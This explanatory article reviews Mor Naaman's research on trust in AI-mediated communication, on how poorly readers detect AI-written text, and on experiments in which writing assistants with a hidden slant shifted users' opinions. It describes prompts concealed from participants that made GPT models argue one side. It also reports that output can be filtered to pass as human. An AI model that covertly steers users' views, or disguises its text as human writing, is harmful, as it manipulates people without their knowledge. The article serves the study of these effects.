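# Mor Naaman on how opinionated language models shift users' views

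## Who is Mor Naaman, and what has he found about trust in AI-written text?

Mor Naaman is the Don and Mibs Follett professor of information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford, led a research team at Yahoo! Research Berkeley and taught at Rutgers before joining Cornell. He works on technology, media and democracy, with a focus on how trustworthy the information around us is, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mor Naaman* page. That page lists him as associate dean for technical programs, while Tech Policy Press' *Mor Naaman* page lists him as associate dean for faculty affairs; neither page is dated. His group's experiments on writing assistants test whether software that helps people write can also shift what they think. They follow a longer series of studies on what happens to trust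 between people when a machine may have written the message.

### How a model's words end up in a person's message

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "Thanks for the invitation, I'd", the token "love" will usually get a high probability and "refuse" a low one. These probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Most systems pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same opening can continue in several ways. The procedure doesn't check whether the continuation matches what the writer believes.

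A writing assistant is software that suggests how to continue a text as a person writes it. Gmail has had two well-known versions. Smart Compose proposes the rest of a word or sentence as the user types. Smart replies are short ready-made answers beneath an incoming message that the user can tap, edit or ignore. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) cite a figure that smart replies accounted for 12% of all Gmail messages in 2017, or about 6.7 billion emails a day.

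In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy named this practice and defined it as communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. Suppose a colleague emails to suggest lunch on Thursday, and the recipient taps Gmail's suggested reply, "Sounds great!" The colleague then reads an enthusiastic reply worded by software, usually with no sign that it was.

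The phrase "on a person's behalf" excludes asking Siri or Alexa a question, because the assistant represents nobody. Hancock and colleagues also excluded Facebook's ranking of posts, because they thought a definition covering every algorithm between two people would be too broad to be useful. The definition still covers a wide range, from correcting a word's spelling to writing a whole message, and from offering suggestions for the sender to pick from to carrying on the conversation with little supervision. The researchers also noted that Gmail's suggestions skewed positive, and guessed that at Gmail's scale this could change how people write even when they don't use the tool.

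### Distrust in a mixed set

The group's early trust experiments used only text written by people. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed readers real Airbnb host profiles and varied only what the readers believed about them. Readers scored each host from 0 to 100 on three statements: that the host keeps a clean and safe home, will care about the guest's needs, and won't harm or scam anyone. The trust score was the average of the three.

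First, 389 people (after exclusions) rated the same ten host profiles. One group believed the hosts had written them. The other watched a ten-second demonstration of a fictitious system that turned a Facebook page into a host profile, and believed this system had written all ten. Average trust was the same in both groups, at 66.64.

The researchers then told just under 200 new readers that some profiles came from the AI system and others from the hosts, without saying which. This time, the more readers suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. On a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", each step towards AI was associated with a drop in trust of 2.5 points for hosts whose profiles had rated highly in earlier research, and of less than one point for hosts whose profiles had rated badly.

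Cause and effect in that pattern could be reversed, since a reader who dislikes a profile may conclude that a machine wrote it. So the team ran a randomised version. A separate panel rated 100 fresh profiles for how machine-like they seemed, and the researchers kept the 15 most and the 15 least AI-like. A control group, who thought that hosts had written everything, rated the AI-like profiles slightly higher (71.1 against 69.3). Readers who were told that the set mixed host-written and AI-generated profiles rated the AI-like ones lower, by 1.3 points when nothing marked them, 2.5 when a label called them generated, and 3.2 when readers had to guess the source before scoring. Compared with the 1.8-point lead in the control group, these were shifts of about 3, 4.4 and 5 points. The 3-point shift was significant only in the analysis that allowed for how trusting each reader was in general. The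 shifts are real but modest, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 16.7.

Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Uncertainty about the source can't be the whole cause, because clearly labelled profiles lost trust too. The researchers suggest that readers ignore the source when it is the same for every profile, since it doesn't help them tell hosts apart. In a mixed set, which almost any real platform now is, the source becomes a cue and readers give it a lot of weight. One participant called AI-written profiles handy "but also a bit lazy", and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. This explanation fits the results, although the studies didn't test it directly.

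### Readers look for the wrong signs

Trusting AI text less is only useful if readers can identify it, and with the models of the early 2020s they couldn't. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, this time using real AI output. They further trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, on self-descriptions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. Participants then read profiles, half of them generated and half genuine. In the three main experiments they identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Neither a cash bonus for accuracy nor feedback after each answer helped.

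Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so their errors weren't random and they shared some mistaken rules. The researchers therefore ran two regressions on the same features of the texts, one predicting which texts readers called AI and one predicting which texts AI had written. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature made "AI" more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made "AI" less likely.

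| Feature of the text | Odds ratio: readers called it AI | Odds ratio: AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Conversational words | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |

Nonsense and repetition were signs of machine-written text, but readers gave them too little weight. Readers also suspected a machine when they saw bad grammar, rare word pairs or long words, though these pointed to a human writer. They took talk of family and the word "I" as signs of a person, but neither helped to tell the two apart. The texts still contained enough evidence for a crude rule to classify 58.8% of profiles correctly. The rule flagged any profile that at least one in three outside raters had found nonsensical or repetitive.

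The team then showed that someone could exploit these habits. They trained classifiers on readers' past judgments and used them to select the 20% of a new batch of AI profiles most likely to pass as human. Readers judged those profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. The language models were the same as before, so all the gain came from filtering their output.

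GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now outdated, and the finding about feedback has not held up in every study. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, both continuing the same source text. Readers without feedback picked out the human passage 55.4% of the time. Readers who saw the answer after every pair did so 65.1% of the time, and improved as they went along. Those without feedback did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below chance. They also relied heavily on the assumption that the passage that was easier to read was the human one, a habit that feedback weakened.

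Several differences could explain why feedback worked here and not in 2022, and I wouldn't attribute the change to any one of them. The Czech readers had two texts side by side, which is an easier task, and the feedback showed both with their true labels. The model, the language and the kinds of text were also different. People reading an email don't have a human-written version to compare it with, and even the trained readers, most of them young and university-educated, were wrong about one time in three.

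### What suspicion costs, and whom

Hohenstein and colleagues, including Naaman, studied live conversation, which is two-way, unlike a profile. They had 219 pairs of crowdworkers discuss a policy question in a messaging app built for the study, and randomly assigned each person to see Google's smart replies or not. Access to smart replies raised the number of messages sent per minute by about 10%. Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies and rated the partner.

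The more someone thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less close they felt. Actual use improved both ratings. The evidence for this benefit is stronger than the evidence for the penalty, because access to smart replies was randomly assigned and nobody could see which of their partner's messages were smart replies. The researchers could therefore use the assignment to estimate the effect of the replies themselves. The penalty is only a correlation, and someone who found their partner cold may have inferred from this that the partner was using smart replies. People's guesses seem to have been only loosely related to actual use, with a correlation of 0.22.

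Another experiment, with 291 pairs, varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones (effect size d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation). The differences nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the tapped replies from the transcripts. The suggestions affected the tone of these conversations because people sent them, and there was little sign that seeing them changed what people typed themselves.

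Some people may be suspected of using AI more than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked 940 Americans across three experiments to assess fictional freelancers, each with a name, a photograph and a sample press release. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound like AI, using the rarer words and wordier sentences that had misled readers in the earlier detection experiments. They also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

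Readers suspected men of using AI more often than women (42.2% against 35.3%), a gap that appeared in the AI-sounding texts. They suspected White and Black freelancers at similar rates (40.2% and 37.2%, not a significant difference). They suspected freelancers with East Asian names and faces more often than White ones (42.0% against 35.1%), but that gap was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style, so I would not rely on it. At the same level of suspicion, no group got lower quality or hiring scores than another.

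The general penalty was much larger than any of these gaps. In the gender experiment, willingness to hire was around 70 to 80 out of 100 when readers saw no sign of AI, and about 40 when they strongly suspected it. Part of that drop may again be because readers who thought poorly of the writing then suspected AI. Still, all of these texts began as human writing, and the edits that made some of them look like AI were done by hand. Pal (2026) reported in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that by October 2026 writers were rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because others might mistake polished prose for a machine's.

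### When nobody asks who wrote it

In most of these experiments, the researchers raised the subject of AI. Ordinary readers get no such prompt, and a preregistered study from November 2026 suggests that this changes the result. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, rework six real posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. The 214 participants each rated one original and three altered posts before AI was mentioned, then judged which ones a person had written alone.

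The alteration had no detectable effect on trust. The difference was 0.016 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125, so an average effect of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely for these posts. The study used only six posts, though, which limits how far the result generalizes, and ratings varied far more from post to post than between human and altered versions.

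Participants also had trouble spotting the alteration when asked. They were right in 49.1% of judgments, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. They recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones, because they tended to assume a human author when in doubt. They flagged posts more often when the model had been asked not to sound like AI than when it had simply been asked to refine the text.

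This need not contradict the Replicant Effect. In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues found distrust only among readers who believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written text, and Joos and colleagues argue that the readers in their own study had little reason to wonder about the source. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" tended to rate the altered ones lower, which fits this explanation, though the correlation was weak and came from a questionnaire.

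Expertise doesn't seem to help readers recognize AI-written text either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people with a machine-learning background three versions of research abstracts, including the human original, one edited by a model, and one that a model had written from the full paper. These readers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident in their judgments. They rated the edited abstracts best and the fully generated ones worst, but their beliefs about authorship, right or wrong, also affected their scores. The sample was small, and so was the model, Llama 3.1 8B.

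Open disclosure does make readers think about the source, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found the content.

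These findings matter for influence because readers can only discount a machine's contribution if they notice it. Readers do rate a text lower when they suspect a machine wrote it, but they also suspect human writing and miss much of what machines produce. One of the four LinkedIn instructions was to add an idea that the author had never had. Readers caught those posts more often than the others, though still only about half the time, and rated them as more trustworthy than posts the model had only refined. A model's idea can evidently appear under a person's name and benefit from that person's credibility. None of these studies measured whether anyone's opinion changed, and nearly all of them looked at the message's recipient. Writers are in a different position because they know that software made the suggestions they accept. Naaman's group measured writers' own views in its 2023 co-writing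 experiment.

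## What did the 2023 co-writing experiment do and find?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat, Naaman and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them wrote with an assistant whose suggestions mostly took one side. The researchers wanted to know whether this changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

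### Persuasion without a persuader

An opinionated language model produces one view on a question more often than others, by design or by accident. In a writing assistant, that view becomes the easiest to express, because the sentence is already on the screen and the writer only has to accept it. Jakesch and colleagues called the resulting influence latent persuasion. It can occur without anyone writing a message to change people's minds, which is how persuasion usually starts.

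The experiment built on research into defaults, which influence what people do by making one choice more convenient. For example, more people enrol in a pension when the enrolment box on the form is already ticked. Anyone filling in the form can see the tick, but a writer sees one suggestion at a time and can't tell how often the model would have produced the opposite argument. The model's developers may not know either, and the model's slant may vary between users and products.

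### How hidden prompts set the assistant's side

The researchers built a web page that looked like a Reddit discussion thread and asked participants to reply to its question in at least five sentences. They took the question from ProCon.org, a website about controversial issues. The question is political and easy to discuss, and they judged it not so divisive that fixed views would interfere.

Participants came from Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and earned $1.50 for a task that took 5.9 minutes on average. Six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was not nationally representative. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group of 507 wrote without an assistant, 508 people had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that was critical of it.

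Whenever a participant with an assistant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent their text to the most powerful version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered. About 1.5 seconds after the participant paused, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear in grey, letter by letter. Participants could accept it one word at a time by pressing tab, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

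GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers could control which side it argued by adding text that participants never saw. They put the debate question and an instruction before each participant's writing. The instruction was "Explain why social media is good for society", or "bad" for the critical assistant. This worked until a participant argued firmly for the other side, when the suggestions began to support that side too. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence in support of the assistant's assigned view.

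Suppose someone with the favourable assistant had written: "Teenagers compare themselves with strangers all day. It makes them miserable." GPT-3 would have received the instruction to explain why social media is good, then the first sentence, then the reminder, then the second sentence. It would likely have continued with something like "However, it also helps them find friends who share their interests." The participant would have seen this continuation but not the instruction or the reminder.

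To check that the prompts worked, the researchers had independent judges rate a sample of the suggestions. Of the model's full-sentence suggestions, 86% supported the intended view and 8% were balanced. When a participant began a sentence and the model completed it, 62% supported the intended view and 19% were balanced, so participants could steer the assistant to some extent by starting sentences themselves. The researchers had also tried training the model further to favor one side, but the resulting models were less consistent than the ones given two lines of hidden text.

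### What people wrote

The researchers split the finished posts into 9,223 sentences and recruited 500 people to judge them all, whether the participant had typed them or accepted them from the model. Each judge decided whether each of 25 sentences argued that social media is good for society, bad for it, both or neither. "Social media also helps to create a sense of community", for example, counted as good. When more than one judge rated a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

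The table shows the results for the posts and, in the last two columns, for the later survey on whether social media is good for society.

| Group | Sentences arguing "good" | Sentences arguing "bad" | Survey: "yes" | Survey: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable assistant | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| No assistant | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Critical assistant | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" than controls to argue that social media is good, and that people with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. The percentages don't bear out that wording, because 45 is only 1.6 times 28, and 53 is only 1.5 times 36. The reported figures are odds ratios, which are what the researchers' method, logistic regression, normally produces. The odds of something are the share of cases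 in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't. For "good" sentences the odds were 45/55, or 0.82, with the favourable assistant and 28/72, or 0.39, without one. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.1, which matches 2.04 once rounding is allowed for. The same sum for "bad" sentences gives 2.0. (The paper's text puts the control group's "bad" sentences at 38%, but its chart has 36%. The chart is probably right, since the four control percentages in the text add up to 105%.)

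Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, warn that people often read an odds ratio as "times more likely", which overstates the effect when the outcome is common. The outcome was common in this experiment, where more than a quarter of control sentences argued "good". In Cornell's news release, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) wrote that people with a biased assistant were "twice as likely to write a paragraph" agreeing with it, but the figure describes the odds for single sentences.

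A second analysis gives a better sense of the effect's size. The researchers scored each sentence 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for anything else. Posts written with an assistant differed from control posts by about 0.29 in the direction of the model's view. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.58 gives an effect size of d = 0.5. The researchers call this large, though by the usual rule of thumb it is medium. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.25 to 0.33, is about as narrow as it would be if all 9,223 sentences were independent. Because sentences by the same person tend to agree, counting each post once would widen the interval to roughly 0.22 to 0.36, still well above zero.

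Control posts tended to open with two favourable sentences, then turn critical and end that way. Posts written with either assistant followed much the same course, but were more favourable or more critical from the first sentence on, depending on the assistant.

### What people said in the survey

A post with a model's sentences in it may not match what its author thinks, so the researchers used the survey to measure participants' own views. Its main question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers avoided asking it straight after the writing task so that the link would be less obvious. They chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a shift on this question as large as the one in their pilot studies.

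In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant and 26% of those who had the critical one. Scoring "no", "neutral" and "yes" as −1, 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.02 for the control group and 0.20 for the favourable group. Dividing the gap of 0.18 by a standard deviation of about 0.82 gives an effect size of d = 0.22. For the critical assistant, the effect was d = 0.19 in the other direction. With groups of about 500, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. The attitude shift was less than half the size of the shift in the writing and could be quite small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

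Each effect size can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the assisted group is more favourable than a randomly chosen person from the control group. If opinions in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two randomly chosen people varies more than one person's opinion does. An effect of zero gives 50%. The survey's d = 0.22 gives Φ(0.16), or about 56%, and the d = 0.5 for the writing gives Φ(0.35), or about 64%.

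In 39% of such pairs, the person with the favourable assistant would give the more favourable answer. The control would do so in 27%, and the two would answer alike in 34%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 56%, the same as the bell-curve estimate, even though three possible answers don't form a bell curve. An effect this size would be hard to notice in any one person, but it could matter across a large population because it amounts to ten more people in every hundred saying yes.

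All of these comparisons are with people who had no assistant, because the experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. Having two opposed assistants largely makes up for this. If writing help alone changed how people felt about social media, both groups would have moved the same way, but they moved apart. The gap between them was about twice either group's distance from the controls.

### Were people just saving effort?

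Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions just to finish the task, so Jakesch and colleagues used the keystroke logs to check how many had done so. On average, participants typed 63% of their sentences without any help from the model. They wrote about 25% together with the model, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and the remaining 11.5% came entirely from the model. One in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. Participants took 15% of their sentences entirely from the model when it shared their view, compared with 8% when it contradicted them.

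These figures rule out wholesale copying, but the accepted text could still account for much of the shift in the posts. If the suggestions people accepted took the intended side as often as the suggestions they were shown, fully and partly accepted sentences would have raised the share arguing "good" by about 15 percentage points, out of a total difference of 17. That estimate is probably too high, because people who accepted a favourable sentence might well have written one anyway. Still, it is a reason to treat the writing result mainly as evidence of what people are willing to leave in posts under their own name.

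The researchers also compared fast and slow writers. Posts shifted by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences. Haste evidently added to the effect but didn't explain all of it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers didn't assign people to write quickly or slowly, and accepting suggestions may have made some of them faster. However, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the same sessions in *Reactive Writers* and found that participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time.

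The survey is better evidence against the objection, because someone who presses the tab key to finish sooner has no reason to change their answer to a later question about their own opinion.

### Did they notice?

After the survey, the researchers asked everyone who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of people whose own view matched the model's disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted, though 52% of the latter group agreed. Most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable, including 66% of those it contradicted.

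Only 34% of participants who shared the assistant's view, and 20% of those who did not, agreed that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Naaman told Waldron that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and feels more like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

The wording makes these answers less exact than they look. A participant who thought the suggestions were reasonable but not balanced had no good way to answer. The question about influence has a similar problem, since being inspired by an argument is different from changing one's mind. The results do support the researchers' more cautious conclusion that participants were often unaware of the model's lean.

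### How well the result holds up

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately didn't ask participants for their opinion before they wrote, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The groups can still be compared, since random assignment makes them similar on average at the start. But the experiment can't show which people changed their views, or whether those who initially disagreed with the model moved more or less than the rest. To sort participants into those who agreed with the model and those who didn't, the researchers asked them at the end what they had thought before the task. Even these recollections differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation, which the researchers attributed to the assistant. A small difference that existed from the start would look the same, and only asking beforehand could have ruled that out, although groups of 500 seldom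 differ by that much by chance.

Participants might also have worked out what the study was about and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked, most thought it was about opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Even if 14% of the favourable group had said yes just to please the researchers, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.14, less than the actual gap of 0.18. Some people may have guessed without saying so, but awareness of the model's lean was low, so it's unlikely that many did.

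The strength of the manipulation is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to real products. A commercial assistant is unlikely to take the same side in 86% of its full sentences on a disputed question. The researchers wanted to test what such a model could do, and they accept that most deployed models will have weaker and less consistent leanings. They add that the experiment could understate the problem, because participants used the assistant once, while real users return to the same model for months and other people read what they write with it. These are good reasons to study long-term use, but they don't show that the effects accumulate, since people might equally learn to ignore a tool that keeps favoring one side.

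The experiment also didn't test whether the shift lasts. In explaining why the study did participants little harm, the researchers described the shift as "likely transient, inconsequential" and no greater than what advertising ordinarily produces. They still contacted participants later to explain the experiment and link to a nonpartisan summary of the arguments, and 1,469 people completed that follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that, among UK adults who discussed political issues with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. But the chatbot in that study openly argued a case over several turns, so the figure may not apply to suggestions in a text editor.

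Writing tools have also changed since 2023. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 offered a sentence or two at a time, and participants still typed most of their posts. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults received whole paragraphs that newer models had written from the participants' stated views, and were asked to edit each one until it reflected their opinion. They edited the text only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. People who use AI this way leave far more of the wording to the model than the 2023 participants did. It is harder to predict whether their opinions shift more as a result, because they also spend less time composing the argument.

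The published experiment covered only one topic, on which the control group was almost evenly split. Jakesch and colleagues chose it because people had mixed views and were willing to think about it. They said topics with more entrenched opinions would need separate tests. According to Waldron, the team had repeated the experiment on a different topic by May 2023 and again found that the assistants swayed people.

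## Does the effect hold on other topics, and what causes it?

In March 2026 Naaman's group published *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* in *Science Advances*, reporting two more experiments with 2,582 participants and five new topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, led the work with Naaman, Jakesch and three others. This account relies on press coverage and the researchers' statements to reporters. The fullest coverage is Dolan's (2026) *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The coverage gives the main results but not standard deviations, confidence intervals or separate figures for each topic.

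### Five more topics

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote without help. A second group had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests and which suggested about 24 words at a time. The third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

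People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.5, as is common on five-point scales, the new effect would be roughly d = 0.3 to 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in 2023.

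For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view," the assistant continued the sentence with the claim that the penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who had the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its position, but the control group did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that this shift occurred on all four topics.

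The earlier answers let the researchers see individual people change their minds, which wasn't possible in the 2023 experiment. Leaving several weeks between the two surveys also made people less likely to stick to a view because they had just stated it. Since the model leaned left on some topics and right on others, the results can't be explained by AI help generally pushing people in one political direction.

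Many people have firm opinions on some of the new topics, unlike on the 2023 question about social media. But there were only about 270 people per topic, and the researchers divided them into groups with and without an assistant and with and without a warning, so an estimate for the death penalty alone would be imprecise. The assistant also favoured only one side of each topic. A model that favoured the death penalty might have had a larger or smaller effect.

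### Warnings didn't help

About three quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers therefore expected that pointing out the bias would weaken the effect. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci cites earlier research on misinformation, in which warning people beforehand or debriefing them afterwards could give them a kind of immunity. In the second experiment, the team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others just afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

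That result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If the participants had formed four equal groups and their scores had a standard deviation of about 1, the comparison between warned and unwarned writers would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The study could then easily miss a warning that cut a half-point shift by a quarter. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the interventions did not reduce the shift and, more cautiously, that they "didn't reliably reduce" it.

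*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an older parallel, a 1997 Stanford experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played, but these players still rated their own performance higher than players who received neutral feedback. Flattery differs from one-sided arguments, but in both cases the machine's output affected people who knew it was unreliable.

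Williams-Ceci's team now wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each biased suggestion, while the person is deciding what to do with it.

### Reading the arguments, and refusing the suggestions

The static list in the first experiment tested whether people had simply learned some good arguments for standardized tests. People who read the list shifted less than people who had the assistant, so the content of the arguments can't explain the whole effect unless the two groups took in different amounts of it.

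Participants may well have skimmed the list, which they saw before the writing task. The suggestions appeared during the task, when the writer had paused and needed something to say. They also continued the writer's own sentence and were harder to skim than a list on an earlier screen. The comparison shows that autocomplete influences people more than a list they read in advance, but it doesn't separate the effects of timing, fit with the writer's own text, and the option to accept words with a keystroke.

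The study's most surprising result, reported by Dolan, is that views shifted even among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. They made up roughly 30% of those with the assistant. The coverage doesn't include the size of the shift in this group alone. The half-point figure is an average that includes them, and it could be the same if they had not moved at all and everyone else had moved by about 0.65 points.

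The researchers also didn't choose who would refuse the suggestions. In 2023, people accepted fewer suggestions when the model contradicted their views, so those who refused everything probably included a large share of opponents of testing. Comparing them with the whole control group would then make their shift look smaller than it was. But confident writers with their own strong arguments for testing might also have ignored the assistant, which would make the shift look larger. The second experiment helps more because the researchers could compare these people's answers with their earlier ones. Even then, people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the controls in how easily their opinions change.

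*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) provides some separate evidence that suggestions can affect writing without being copied. In the study, 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion. The share of distinct words that appeared in both their text and the AI's was 9.3% when they hadn't seen the suggestion and 10.8% when they had. Participants who said they had used the suggestion often described it as help with direction and framing. However, the rise in word overlap was only just statistically significant, and the difference in similarity of meaning, the measure closest to shared ideas, was not significant.

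### Five possible causes

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues proposed three ways the model might have shifted people's views: by giving them new information, by exerting a kind of social pressure, or by changing what they did while forming an opinion. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three more specific explanations: self-perception, cognitive dissonance and biased scanning. All three fall under the last category because they start from what the person writes. Williams-Ceci also said that the 2026 experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, so the data can only make some explanations more plausible than others.

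Suggestions may shift views by giving writers new information, such as a benefit or harm they hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation. The 2023 posts leaned towards the model's position from the first sentence, whereas earlier research on people writing together had found that arguments changed their views gradually. Most participants also hadn't noticed the model's slant. Both reasons are fairly weak. A suggestion could appear before the writer had finished the first sentence, and some of the early lean was suggested text that people had accepted. People can also learn from one-sided arguments without realising that they are one-sided. The static list is better evidence that new information isn't the full explanation, though it could still be part of it.

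**Social pressure** is another possible explanation, since people adjust their opinions to gain acceptance from others and sometimes treat computers as if they were people. But the 2023 assistant had no name or personality, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with it. Participants did think it was knowledgeable, but that is a reason to believe its suggestions, which is closer to the first explanation than to a wish for approval. If they had changed their views mainly because of its authority, a warning that it was biased should have helped.

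According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed, people with no clear attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who has just written four sentences in favour of fracking may conclude that they support it. In the 2023 study, the model's influence was strongest among people who accepted many suggestions. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if people accepted more suggestions because they already agreed with them. The theory works best for weak attitudes, so it should predict little change in views on the death penalty. It can explain a shift among people who accepted no suggestions only if the suggestions also changed what they typed themselves.

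In **cognitive dissonance** theory, people feel discomfort when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, and they may relieve it by changing the belief. In the standard test, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own view. For example, students might argue for higher tuition fees. The researchers remind some participants that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write the essay. Those who feel free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more discomfort and change their attitudes more.

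Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had reported a very large effect (d = 2.40) with ten people per group. In the replication, freedom to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes. But people who had argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay.

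This supports the general idea that writing for one side can shift a person's attitude, even when they reject that side's view. It also casts doubt on dissonance as the reason, since the factor that should have increased the discomfort had no detectable effect. Dissonance is also harder to apply to the autocomplete studies because nobody in them had to write anything they disagreed with, and people mostly took suggestions they found acceptable.

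Dissonance and self-perception theories also both imply that a warning about the tool's bias should weaken its effect on writers' views. A writer who knows that a biased tool steered the essay can blame the tool, and so has less reason to feel uneasy about the text or to treat it as a guide to their own opinion. This isn't a decisive test of either theory, because most participants didn't believe that the tool had steered them and may never have blamed it.

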